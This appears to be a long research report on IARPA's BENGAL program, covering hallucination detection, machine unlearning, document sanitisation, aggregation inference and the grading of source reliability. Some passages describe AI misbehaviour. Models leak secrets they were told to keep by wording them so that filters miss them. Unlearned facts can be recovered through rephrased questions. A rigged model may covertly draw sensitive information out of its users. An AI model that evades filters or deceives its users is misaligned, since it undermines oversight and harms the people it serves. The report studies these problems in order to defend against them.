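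*FAITH* (2026), a method for training models to be more honest, gets around the difficulty with an answer key. It counts a question as known if at least one of the model's sampled answers matches the key, and uses entropy to tell whether the model answers consistently. This works during training, on questions with established answers, but an analyst who needs the model's answer has no key to check it against.

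Comparing different models' answers can help detect hallucinations without an answer key. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that when each model is consistent with itself, different models disagree more on wrong answers than on right ones. The method uses only the models' text, so it would work on commercial systems and suit BENGAL's requirement that tools carry over between models. It should be weakest on widespread falsehoods, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, and models that learned the same falsehood will agree on it.

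### CEDAR and the effect of temperature

CEDAR varies the randomness of repeated answers to look for more information in them. Heng Ji told Adams that overconfident hallucinations are dangerous because they look identical to confident correct answers, and that current methods miss them.

The setting that the team varies is the temperature. Before software picks a token, it converts the model's raw scores into probabilities. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the standard formula,

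pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 3 and 1, the leading one has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. A low temperature makes answers repeatable, but it cannot correct a wrong association in the model's parameters. For this reason the paper, which deals with industrial uses, does not treat a low temperature as a remedy for hallucination.

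At a very low temperature, the model gives ten identical answers to almost every question, so semantic entropy is near 0 whether its scores were close or far apart. Raising the temperature step by step shows which. In this invented example, each figure is the number of answers out of ten that agree with the most common one.

| Question | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.2 | Most common answer |
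|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of a large country | 10 | 10 | 9 | Right |
| A minister's previous post | 10 | 6 | 3 | Wrong |
| The date of a battle that most websites get wrong | 10 | 10 | 9 | Wrong |

At 0.2 all three answers look equally reliable. By 1.2 the error about the minister is detectable. The curve for the wrong battle date is exactly the same as the curve for the correct capital, so its shape can't be used to distinguish the two.

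Hakkani-Tur told Adams that such "consistency trajectories" outperform standard approaches based on entropy. She said that their shape distinguishes six states: stable knowledge, lucky guesses, stable misinformation, fragile misinformation, answers that are uncertain yet correct, and not knowing. She also said that no method can yet detect a model that is confidently wrong at all temperatures, a state the article labels "fragile misinformation". This label looks like a mistake, because an error that survives every temperature is stable. "Fragile" would suit the error about the minister, which does not persist as the temperature rises. The team does not appear to have published definitions of the six states that would settle the question.

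Five of the six labels depend on whether the answer is true. Someone testing a model on questions with known answers can assign all six, but someone asking it a new question sees only the curve, which is flat for both stable knowledge and stable misinformation. Hakkani-Tur acknowledged this limit when discussing confident errors.

How much trajectories add depends on how many errors are fragile, and the evidence is mixed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested two openly available models, Mistral and Qwen, by asking them to repeat answers that were confident and wrong. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the repetitions gave the same wrong name or thing. At 0.7, the share was 68% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen, and the correct answer appeared less than 7.1% of the time. At 1.0, the wrong answers gave way to incoherent text rather than correct answers. A falling curve may therefore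 show only that the model has begun to produce nonsense, which can also happen when its original answer was true.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found the same drift in a model that forecasts events. As the temperature increased from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement among its answers fell from 66% to 30%, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Yet the share of correct answers stayed at about 37% until the temperature passed 1.6, when the model began to produce malformed output. A decline in agreement helps identify wrong answers only if agreement falls faster for them than for correct ones.

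Raising a model's temperature may not reliably improve hallucination detection. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested hallucination detectors at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures produced more varied answers but did not consistently make the detectors better, and the best temperature differed between datasets. CEDAR's method combines several temperatures, so it might succeed where any single one does not. Hakkani-Tur said it does better than entropy, but the university's article gave no figures, and readers can't judge the claim until the team publishes a comparison on the same questions.

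The Illinois team also plans to control how developers update a model's knowledge, give models a memory that software actively manages, and have a model simulate possible outcomes before it answers. The work covers several languages and media other than text. This is a wide agenda for a short program in which teams are expected to deliver working software along the way.

### Statements from people and statements from machines

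CEDAR also studies hallucination in conversations. Hakkani-Tur says that models invent speakers' names and details, and do so more in long dialogues. She told Adams that models are more likely to agree with an earlier statement if the text attributes it to a human.

*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026), a study from her group, measured this effect by giving four models the same claim in two forms. In one, the model had to say whether a statement was correct. In the other, a "Speaker 2" made the same claim in answer to a question, and the model had to say whether Speaker 2 was correct. One claim was that archaeologists spend most of their time digging. One model rejected it as a statement, because archaeologists also do research and documentation, but accepted it from Speaker 2.

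Average accuracy hides the effect. A model that agrees with speakers more readily gets more of the true claims right and more of the false ones wrong, and the two changes cancel out. Rabbani and colleagues therefore subtract one from the other:

DDS = (change in accuracy on true claims) − (change in accuracy on false claims).

DDS stands for "dialogic deference score". In one example, a model's accuracy on true claims rises from 60% to 75% when a speaker makes them, and its accuracy on false claims falls from 80% to 65%. Its average accuracy is 70% both times, but its DDS is 15 − (−15) = 30 points, which indicates a shift toward agreeing with speakers. A negative score means the model has become more sceptical of them.

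Over 3,244 test items, Qwen-2.5-7B scored +33.8, Gemma-3-12B +29.5 and GPT-4o-mini +9.0. GPT-4o's average of −1.1 was close to neutral, but it scored −53 on graduate-level science questions and +58 on arguments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

Rabbani and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini on a set of general questions, changing only the speaker's label. Names that suggested a different sex or ethnic group made little difference. Calling the speaker "User" barely changed the score, but calling the speaker "LLM" lowered it by 16.2 points, to 17.7 points below the score for "User". These figures match what Hakkani-Tur told Adams, but the paper appeared on January 15, 2026, so most of the work probably predates BENGAL.

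The finding matters for interview transcripts and intercepted conversations, where a model may accept an informant's false claim that it would reject if given the claim on its own. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the two smallest showed the largest effect, so the figures may not carry over to the systems that agencies buy now, which would need their own test.

Hakkani-Tur described two remedies: rewriting a dialogue as a list of factual statements, and attributing earlier remarks to software agents instead of people. Rabbani and colleagues tried the second on Qwen-2.5-7B, and its score fell from 33.8 to 23.5 on nine sets of questions. Telling the model to be honest lowered the score to 10.4 but made the model too sceptical on three of the nine sets. Further training raised accuracy by up to 22 points, but the trained models then failed on the Reddit arguments by agreeing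 with everyone.

Both of Hakkani-Tur's remedies remove information an analyst has to keep. ODNI wants to know who made a claim, how that person knew and why they might lie. A list of "facts" taken from an interrogation doesn't show that they all came from one prisoner. A tool could avoid this by removing the names only while it checks the claims and restoring them in the text the analyst reads.

### Counting the errors

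Agencies choosing a model want to know how often it hallucinates, but published rates depend heavily on what the tester counted. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 10 of them wrong has an error rate of 10% if the tester counts all the questions and 25% if the tester counts only those it answered. Testing a model on questions it answers from memory also gives quite different results from testing it on summaries of a supplied document, so a rate from one test is a poor guide to the other.

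Norman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few scientists had tried to measure comprehensively how common hallucination is. They discuss two well-known tools. The company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that measures how faithful models' summaries are to the source documents, and HaluEval is a collection of 45,000 human-labelled examples. Vectara's test uses yes-or-no judgments of correctness, so a model that added the Selin inference to its summary would probably lose points. An agency that picked the top model on such a leaderboard might therefore be picking the one that infers least.

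Norman and colleagues also concluded that a test has little validity if experts are brought in only after the questions are written. They had written 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions from the start, but the researchers wrote the medical ones from public material and then had a physician supply the diagnoses. BENGAL's university teams, who design their own evaluations without access to classified reports, could easily make the same mistake by asking analysts to look at a finished test.

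The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy is easy to see in forecasting, which is closer to an analyst's work than answering trivia is. The model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* was right about 37% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 50%, regardless of sampling temperature. Because the error is systematic, an agency could partly correct for it by keeping a record of past forecasts and lowering the stated probabilities accordingly.

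### Whether readers notice

Until a tool can separate inventions from inferences, analysts have to do it themselves. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well 560 ordinary adults in the United States do this. The researchers had three models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, write a correct answer, a slightly wrong one and a badly wrong one to each of 54 general questions. Each participant rated the accuracy of nine answers, three of each kind, from 1 to 5. One group saw only the questions and answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run their own searches.

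Participants rated correct answers highest, slightly wrong ones lower and badly wrong ones lowest. Being shown search results or searching for themselves led people to rate the wrong answers lower than the group without results did. Only those who searched for themselves also rated the correct answers higher, and they were more confident in their judgments than either of the other groups.

Analysts work under harder conditions in some ways. The participants were checking answers that can be looked up on Google, but the only evidence for a claim in an intelligence report may be a single cable. The researchers also instructed the models to produce the wrong answers, and unprompted errors may be harder to spot. But analysts are trained to doubt their sources, and most of the participants presumably were not.

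The experiment also contained no inferences. Every answer was either correct or wrong, and a search could show which. Readers who have learned to reject whatever they can't find in the sources might reject the sentence about Selin along with the one about Colonel Havrin, as the entailment check did. Nahar and colleagues' design could test this by adding one more kind of answer, a sound conclusion that no page states.

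## Keeping sensitive information from leaking

A secret can do grave damage to national security if it reaches the wrong person, so intelligence agencies limit who may see it. In its October 2023 draft, IARPA warned that these limits can also threaten national security by keeping agencies from working together and delaying urgently needed information. If one agency has an informant's account of a planned attack and another has the attacker's travel records, both may miss the plot.

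A language model makes this dilemma harder. An agency could train one model on all its reports for every analyst to use, but the model could not dependably withhold what a particular analyst may not see. McKinnon wrote on a slide that language models "do not allow failproof sharing of information across different levels of sensitivity". A team working on this topic therefore has to measure both how much useful information a model shares and how much sensitive information it discloses, because a model that refuses every question leaks nothing but is useless.

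IARPA suggested research on deleting information from trained models, removing secrets from documents, and detecting when someone is combining harmless facts to work out a secret. The BENGAL work known so far, on hallucination and machine-written text, does not address these goals. As of early October 2026, Carnegie Mellon and Southern California do not appear to have published any BENGAL-funded work on secrecy. For now, the evidence on whether these goals are achievable comes from other research.

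### Deleting a fact from a model

IARPA wanted "unlearning" methods that could remove information about one person, or everything a model had learned from one document, without otherwise affecting the model's performance. Retraining the model from scratch without the document would do this, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the parameters of the trained model.

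The usual method reverses ordinary training. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, L, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 90% contributes 0.1 to the average, and one with a probability of 1% contributes 4.6. A developer collects a forget set F, the texts to delete, and a retain set R, texts that the model should still know. Software then adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

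−L(F; θ) + L(R; θ).

The first term raises the loss on the text to forget, and the second holds it down on the text to keep. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, call this method "gradient difference". They warn that the first term alone can make the loss rise without limit, and the model may end up answering everything with nonsense. One variant replaces the second term with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities on R. Another, negative preference optimisation, changes the first term so that it levels off once the text has become improbable.

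Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's internal computations. As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, which the later layers use. RMU picks one layer and minimises

‖h(F) − c·u‖² + α‖h(R) − h₀(R)‖²,

where u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the layer's output in that direction, h₀ is the layer's output in the original model, and α balances the two terms. On text about the forbidden subject, the layer then passes on something close to noise, which gives the later layers little to build an answer on. On other text it should behave as before.

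Ramakrishna and colleagues tested unlearning in a public competition. They trained two openly available models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise short documents, about half of which were to be deleted. The documents were invented stories, invented biographies with false phone and Social Security numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams sent in their code, and the organisers ran it on documents the teams had not seen, because a team that had them could have cheated by retraining a model on only the ones to keep. Intelligence agencies also have to restrict who sees the documents to be deleted. An unlearning program must read a secret to delete it, so whoever prepares real secrets for deletion needs permission to see them.

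The organisers asked each model to complete the documents and answer questions about them, and gave it a general knowledge exam. They also ran a membership test, which tries to tell from the model's loss on a text whether that text was in its training data. Random guessing would rank a training text above a new one half the time. The closer the test came to this 50%, the higher the model scored, from 0 for perfect detection to 1 for exactly 50%. The final score, shown here for the larger model, is the average of the three results.

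| Team | Forgetting the right documents | Membership test | General knowledge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

ZJUKLAB's model answered as if it had forgotten the documents, but its score of 0.048 on the membership test means that the test got the ranking right, or exactly backwards, about 98% of the time. The model gave the deleted texts probabilities that were either still high or unnaturally low, and either pattern would help an outsider who can see those probabilities work out what an agency had tried to delete. SHA256 would have won, but its model's exam result fell almost to 0.25, the expected result of guessing on a four-choice test, and the rules required a model to keep 75% of its original result. Even the winner's model lost about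 a tenth of its original result.

Other tests show the same damage. In TOFU, a common benchmark unconnected with BENGAL, models must forget the profiles of invented authors. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten existing methods on it. When the methods had to delete 5% of the authors, five of the ten left the model with a utility score of exactly 0. One of these five still earned an overall score of 0.47, because the overall score averages utility with forgetting, and a model with no utility can score very high on forgetting. Anyone choosing a method for an agency should therefore look at the utility and forgetting scores separately.

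### Whether the fact is gone or only hidden

A model that fails to answer a question about a deleted fact may still produce the fact when asked in another way. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested this with 25 facts about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question supplies the answer, 73 seconds, and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question leaves out the name and refers to the disaster of January 1986. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question brings it out.

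The table gives the share of the 25 facts that a 3-billion-parameter model still produced. The training material for unlearning contained only direct questions.

| Method | Direct questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 16% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 16% | 96% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% |
| JensUn++ (Peleg and colleagues' own method) | 0% | 4% |

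RMU appears to work on direct questions, but every fact was still in the model. Most methods improved greatly when Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions to the training material. The share of facts that could still be recovered fell from 96% to 12% with negative preference optimisation and to 0% with JensUn++, but stayed at 100% with RMU. The JensUn++ result is encouraging, but it covers only 25 facts, and even if those were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 11%.

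The methods also deleted too much. The original model answered 44% of other questions about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Four of the six methods tested, including JensUn++, reduced this to 0% when unlearning used only direct questions. An agency that deleted knowledge of one operation from a model might similarly lose everything the model knew about the ministry involved.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, distinguish three results of unlearning. Behavioural suppression stops the model from producing the information in reply to ordinary questions. Representation-level attenuation weakens the traces of it inside the network. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one trained without the information. None of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, and they consider the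 standard benchmarks good at detecting suppression but unable to prove that the information is gone. Other researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed, most easily when they had the model's parameters. For dangerous technical knowledge, Shankar and colleagues regard only true forgetting as a meaningful defence. State secrets probably need the same standard, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained a copy of the model would have the time and expertise to try to recover them.

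A newer approach uses the model's training history. University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* describes a method presented in April 2026, Model State Arithmetic. Developers usually save copies of a model during training in case of a crash. The method takes a copy, θ₀, from before the model saw the unwanted text, briefly trains it on that text to get θ₁, and subtracts the change from the final model:

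θ_new = θ_final − k(θ₁ − θ₀),

where k sets the size of the correction. The university reports that the method removed the targeted information while preserving the model's reasoning, but its announcement gives no figures. An agency that adapts an open model to its own reports could save such copies itself. For information that came with a commercial model, it would have to rely on the vendor.

Peleg and colleagues found that several methods for removing a fact left the model producing gibberish or harmful inventions about real people, so an agency that protects a secret this way may add to its hallucination problem. They trained JensUn++ to reply that it cannot verify the information. This is safer for the reader, but if a model answers every question about a railway yard except one, the refusal reveals where the secret is. Agencies avoid this in replies to public requests by neither confirming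 nor denying that records exist. A model would similarly have to refuse whole classes of questions, including those whose answers aren't secret.

### The filters IARPA ruled out

An agency could instead leave the secret in the model and have a second program block any answer that contains it. IARPA ruled this out without giving a reason. Such a filter fails when it doesn't recognise the secret in the answer.

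*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret, told them not to reveal it, and had them write stories. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens above the Atlantic. The passage quoted in the study never uses the word, so a filter searching for it would have let the passage through. A guesser choosing between two possible secrets was right in 328 of 420 guesses from Opus 4.6's stories, or 78%, compared with the 50% expected from chance. Results for three other models ranged from 70% to 79%.

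*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a secret in a model's input can influence its answers to unrelated questions, even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. A classifier trained on those answers could infer facts about users' health and finances. A second attack recovered complete Social Security numbers from an assistant similar to commercial ones. Each answer looks harmless to a filter because the information is in the pattern of word choices.

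These studies support IARPA's decision to look beyond filters, but unlearning does not resolve its dilemma either. It deletes information for everyone, including people with permission to see it, so an agency would need a separate model for each set of permissions. At a July 2025 roundtable, FPF, a privacy think tank, distinguished between removing information from a model and removing it from a whole AI system. An agency could keep secrets out of the model's parameters and have the search program retrieve only documents that the current user may read, so the model would have no secrets to leak to that user. The agency would then use unlearning only for accidents, such as a misfiled report that ended up in the training data.

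Separate retrieval works less well when several people share a conversation. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that models leak substantially more in group conversations than tests with one user suggest, because they lose track of who may know what. Smaller open models, which organisations often choose for sensitive data because they can run them on their own machines, did worse than the leading commercial ones. Existing defences helped only partly and made the models less useful. A joint task force that put one assistant in a channel shared by several agencies would have this problem.

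### Removing a secret from a document

IARPA's second request is for a tool that removes sensitive information from documents an agency wants to share or give to a model. Given a description of what is secret, such as how the agency obtained a report, the tool should "verifiably" remove that information and any detail from which a reader could infer it, while preserving the document's meaning.

Suppose a note-taker at the minister's meeting of 4 May tells an agency that the minister has cancelled an exercise, and the agency writes all of this in a report. The foreign government suspects a leak and considers 500 officials equally likely to be the source, so the probability that it was the note-taker is 0.2%. The agency deletes the reference to the note-taker and shares the rest. If the foreign government sees this version, only five people besides the minister attended, and nobody else had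 heard of the decision, the probability rises to 20%. The agency could instead write only that the exercise will not take place. If 40 people know this by the time the report appears, the probability is 2.5%. But readers wouldn't know who made the decision or when, and couldn't judge how close the source was to it.

To verify the removal, the agency must know more than the document's text. It would have to show that the document barely helps a reader name the source, even if that reader already knows the attendance list, the ministry's habits and every other document the agency has released. If a second sanitised report describes another meeting, and only two of the five people attended both, the note-taker has a 50% chance of being the source, even though each report passed its own check.

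Language models now make such inferences easy. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had models guess personal details of Reddit users from their posts. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. One post revealed its writer's city without naming it, by mentioning a wait at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne. Staab and colleagues found that ordinary anonymisation tools, which mostly remove names, places and numbers, offered little protection.

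Models can also infer a withheld fact from separate training documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a model on documents that gave only an unnamed city's distances from known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, although no document named it. Such inference was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complex facts. Still, a model could infer a city's name even if an agency had deleted it from every report before training.

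*Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, by Rollings and Oard, studies "mosaicing", the inference of protected facts from released ones. They note that the cost of manual review limits how much agencies can examine, so large quantities of harmless information remain unreleased. A collection of 100 documents contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, any of which might reveal something that no single document does. Rollings and Oard model the risk both as questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer and as missing links in a network of facts, and they look for ways to prevent the inference.

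A tool could automate the check by having one model try to infer the secret and another rewrite whatever gave it away, until the first model fails. Staab and colleagues proposed such a loop in 2024. It is a good prototype for IARPA's request, but it shows only that one model failed to infer the secret. A stronger model, or a person with a document the tool lacked, might succeed.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker. A program that writes the sanitised text satisfies it at level ε if, for any two versions of the original that differ only in the secret, and any possible output,

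P(output | version 1) ≤ e^ε × P(output | version 2).

The program picks its words partly by chance, and the rule limits how much the secret can change the probability of any text. With ε = 1, a reader's odds on any value of the secret can rise by a factor of at most 2.7, whatever else the reader knows. The note-taker's probability could then rise from 0.2% to at most about 0.5%.

MBZUAI's *Keeping secrets with differential privacy* (2026) describes DP-Fusion, a method that researchers at this Abu Dhabi university developed for documents containing private details. It compares the text a model would write with and without the sensitive passages and limits the difference. Its lead researcher, Rushil Thareja, acknowledges that removing everything would give maximum privacy and no utility. The guarantee covers only passages that someone has marked as sensitive, so in the example a person would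 have to realise that the meeting date was one of them. It also weakens with repetition, because the limits multiply. After ten reports from the same informant, each with ε = 1, the permitted factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too large to protect anyone.

### Harmless questions that add up

Intelligence services knew about this kind of inference long before language models. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a study of how to measure what people's public traces reveal, cites the NSA's history of Purple Dragon, the Vietnam-era inquiry that led to the US government's operations security program. With a language model, a user can make inferences in minutes that once took weeks of reading.

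IARPA wanted methods that estimate from a set of queries how likely a user is to be seeking a particular secret. Suppose the secret is that an agency has an informant in the railway yard at Selin. A user asks which reports this year mention the yard, which of those came from human sources, and who was on duty on the dates they cover. Each question has an innocent explanation, but together they may suggest that the user is looking for the informant.

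Assume that 1% of users want to identify the informant, and that each of them has a 60% chance of asking any one of these questions. Other users have a 10% chance, so each question is six times likelier from a seeker. If the questions are independent, the probability that someone who asks all three is a seeker is

(0.01 × 6³) / (0.01 × 6³ + 0.99) = 2.16 / 3.15 ≈ 69%.

After one question it is 6%, and after two it is 27%, so the third question accounts for most of the alarm.

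Real questions are rarely independent. An analyst writing an ordinary study of rail traffic who asks the first question will probably ask the second, and then the third. Suppose that innocent users who ask the first question go on to ask the second 30% of the time, and those who ask both go on to ask the third 40% of the time, while seekers still ask each question 60% of the time. A seeker is then only twice as likely as an innocent user to ask the second question and 1.5 times as likely to ask the third, so the combined factor is 6 × 2 × 1.5 = 18, compared with 216 for independent questions. The table shows the probability that a user who asks all three is a seeker.

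| Share of users who are seekers | Independent questions | Dependent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The 1% in the example is high for a workforce in which everyone has passed a security investigation. If 100,000 people use a system and 10 of them are seekers, about 2 of the 10 will ask all three questions. If the questions are dependent, about 1,200 innocent users will also ask all three. Security officers would have to investigate about 600 people for each seeker they found, and would still miss eight of the ten.

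More innocent users are flagged as the agency guards more secrets. Even if an innocent user had a 0.1% chance of being flagged for any one secret, a system that watched for 1,000 secrets would flag 63% of innocent users at least once, assuming the flags are independent.

The draft also makes a more promising request, for methods to identify when harmless facts can be combined to derive a secret. This does not require judging the user's motives. If 40 people work in the yard and each is equally likely to be the informant, the probability for any one of them is 2.5%. If the three answers show that only two of the 40 were on duty on every relevant date, the probability rises to 50% for each of those two. A tool that tracked this probability could withhold the third answer from anyone not entitled to know, whatever their motives. It would inconvenience honest analysts, and it could not account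 for what a user had learned from a colleague or another system. But its errors would depend on facts that the agency can check, whereas nobody knows the true share of seekers.

Automated assistants make this kind of record more important. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) proposes a benchmark, MemJoin, for privacy risks that build up across an assistant's separate sessions. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) covers research assistants that can read private files and also search the open web, where others can see their queries. An analyst's assistant that looked up the staff roster, the train timetable and the street plan of Selin would reveal to the search engine's operator which yard interested the agency. MosaicLeaks scores this leakage by having an adversary make claims from the queries and a judge compare them with the private files. A claim can count as a leak even if some details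 are vague, but a plausible generality does not.

IARPA also asked for the reverse, a way to estimate from a model's replies whether it is trying to get secrets out of the user. In the program's publicity, IARPA quoted McKinnon's warning that models may hide threats from their users, including the "elicitation of sensitive information". The Bayesian calculation is the same, but the evidence is easier to gather because one model talks to many people. If a rigged model is only 5% more likely than a sound one to ask the follow-up questions seen in each conversation, 100 independent conversations multiply the odds that the model is rigged by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. A sound model for comparison is hard to find, however, because ordinary assistants also ask users for details.

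### Testing with invented secrets

BENGAL bans classified data, so teams must test all of this on substitute data. A university laboratory could not lawfully hold real secrets, and using them in a test could leak them. Companies saw a market for substitute data. In *MORSE Corp Overview*, a presentation for the program, Mathes offered unclassified synthetic datasets.

Invented secrets also make better experiments, because the tester knows exactly which documents contain them and can compare the model with one that never saw those documents. Ramakrishna and colleagues avoided real novels because a model may have learned a famous plot from reviews and encyclopedias, and deleting the book would not remove what it learned from those other sources. They gave their invented people Social Security numbers starting with 900, a range the government does not issue, so the numbers could not belong to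 anyone real.

This neatness is also the main weakness. Peleg and colleagues object that teaching a model new facts and then removing them does not resemble removing facts from a deployed model, where they are entangled with everything else it has learned. A real informant has colleagues, a career, a travel history and perhaps a mention in the local press. A foreign service knows much of this and can combine it with what a model reveals. An invented informant has only the background that the test's designers wrote, so an attacker has few outside facts to exploit, and a sanitising tool will look safer than it is.

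Detecting aggregation is even harder to simulate, because the result depends on how often honest analysts ask suspicious combinations of questions. A team can hire people to play analysts and seekers, but it would have to guess the proportions. The table above shows how much these proportions matter, and only an agency's own query logs could supply them.

Classified documents that the government has since released in full could serve as a compromise. Some exist in two versions, an early one with passages blacked out and a later one without, so a team could test whether a model recovers the missing passages from the early version and other documents of its time. The team would have to make sure that the model had not been trained on the full version. Because BENGAL requires its teams to deliver software that runs on other people's machines, an agency could also repeat the tests on real secrets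 inside its own network. The results would probably be secret too, and might never reach the researchers who could correct the methods.

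## Unreliable and poisoned sources

A model may give bad answers because the documents it draws on are careless, partisan or deliberately false. BENGAL's last topic covers such documents. In the October 2023 draft, IARPA suggested research on rating a source's reliability, inferring its intentions in a way a user can follow, measuring how far sources corroborate one another, and extracting reliable intelligence from incomplete or biased content. The shorter description on IARPA's current page leaves out corroboration.

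IARPA wanted the ratings to help protect the data on which developers train models and to judge incoming information, especially when a model has to interpret a developing situation from a few reports. Errors in the two kinds of data need different remedies. An agency can delete a false report from the collection its model searches, and later answers will no longer depend on it. If a model learned the falsehood in training, the agency has to make the model unlearn it, which is difficult, and it usually can't inspect a vendor's training data for other errors.

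### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence services have graded sources by hand since at least the Second World War. The best-known scheme is the Admiralty code, and NATO forces still use a version of it. An officer grades each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
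|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record, and the number depends on how well the source's report fits what else the officer knows. If an informant with a good record passes on a rumour that satellite images contradict, the report might be a B5. If a propaganda site reports a flood that three weather services also report, it might be an E1. A single score would put both somewhere in the middle without showing whether the source or the content was in doubt.

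A grade of F means that the officer has no record by which to judge the source, not that the source is worse than an E. Most new websites and social media accounts fall into this category. A useful tool therefore has to be able to answer "cannot be judged", just as a truthful chatbot has to be able to answer "I don't know".

The code doesn't define its terms with numbers, so two officers can mean different things by "usually reliable". ODNI solved the same problem for likelihood terms by giving each one a probability range. The letter also grades a source as a whole, although a state news agency may be accurate about ministers' travel and worthless about casualties. Software could keep a separate record for each subject, which few human graders have time to do, but someone would still have to establish later which of the source's claims were true.

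### What a biased source can still reveal

How much a report should change an analyst's mind depends on how many times more likely the source is to publish it if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a government newspaper has a 90% chance of reporting that a bridge survived an attack if it did survive, and a 60% chance of reporting the same if it fell. The report is then 1.5 times as likely if the bridge survived (0.90 / 0.60), so it should raise an analyst's estimate that the bridge survived from 50% to only 60%.

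Now suppose the paper reports that the bridge was destroyed. It would report this 30% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 30, which takes the analyst from even odds to 97%. The newspaper has the same letter grade in both cases, but its admission is much stronger evidence than its denial because the admission goes against what the government wants readers to believe.

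IARPA's requests about intentions and extraction belong together because estimating the 1% requires a view of what the newspaper is trying to achieve. If the government might fake the loss to draw enemy troops forward, the 1% could be 10%, and the ratio would fall from 30 to 3. IARPA wanted such inferences to be explainable. A tool would therefore have to show its grounds, such as who owns the paper and what it has admitted before, so that the analyst could dispute them.

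*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests whether models take a source's motives into account. Its test items come in pairs that make the same claim, but one version adds a conflict of interest. In one pair, a customer's executive reports that the software company Aurex has a retention rate of only 45%, and the second version adds that the customer is now building something similar. A model that reasons well about sources should trust the second version less. IARPA's teams could build the same kind of test from news reports by adding or removing a line about who owns the outlet.

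### Counting corroboration

Corroboration is powerful only when the sources are independent. Suppose that an analyst starts at even odds on a claim, and that each report of it is three times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Five independent reports multiply the odds by three each time, which gives

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243,

or odds of 243 to 1 and a probability of 99.6%. If four of the five outlets copied the first, the copies add nothing. The odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75%.

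An analyst seldom knows for certain whether outlets copied one another, and even a small doubt matters a great deal. Assume that an outlet publishes the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false, which keeps the ratio at three. Assume also a 10% chance that all five outlets take their stories from one feed, so that they all publish whenever one does. The odds after five reports are then

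(0.9 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.130 / 0.0203 ≈ 6.4.

A 10% chance that the outlets copied a shared feed lowers the ratio from 243 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Five independent outlets would all publish the same falsehood only about once in 3,000 cases, so if all five carry a false claim, they almost certainly copied it from the shared feed. A tool that quantifies corroboration therefore has to focus mainly on where the reports came from. ODNI's sourcing rule similarly directs analysts to cite the most original source.

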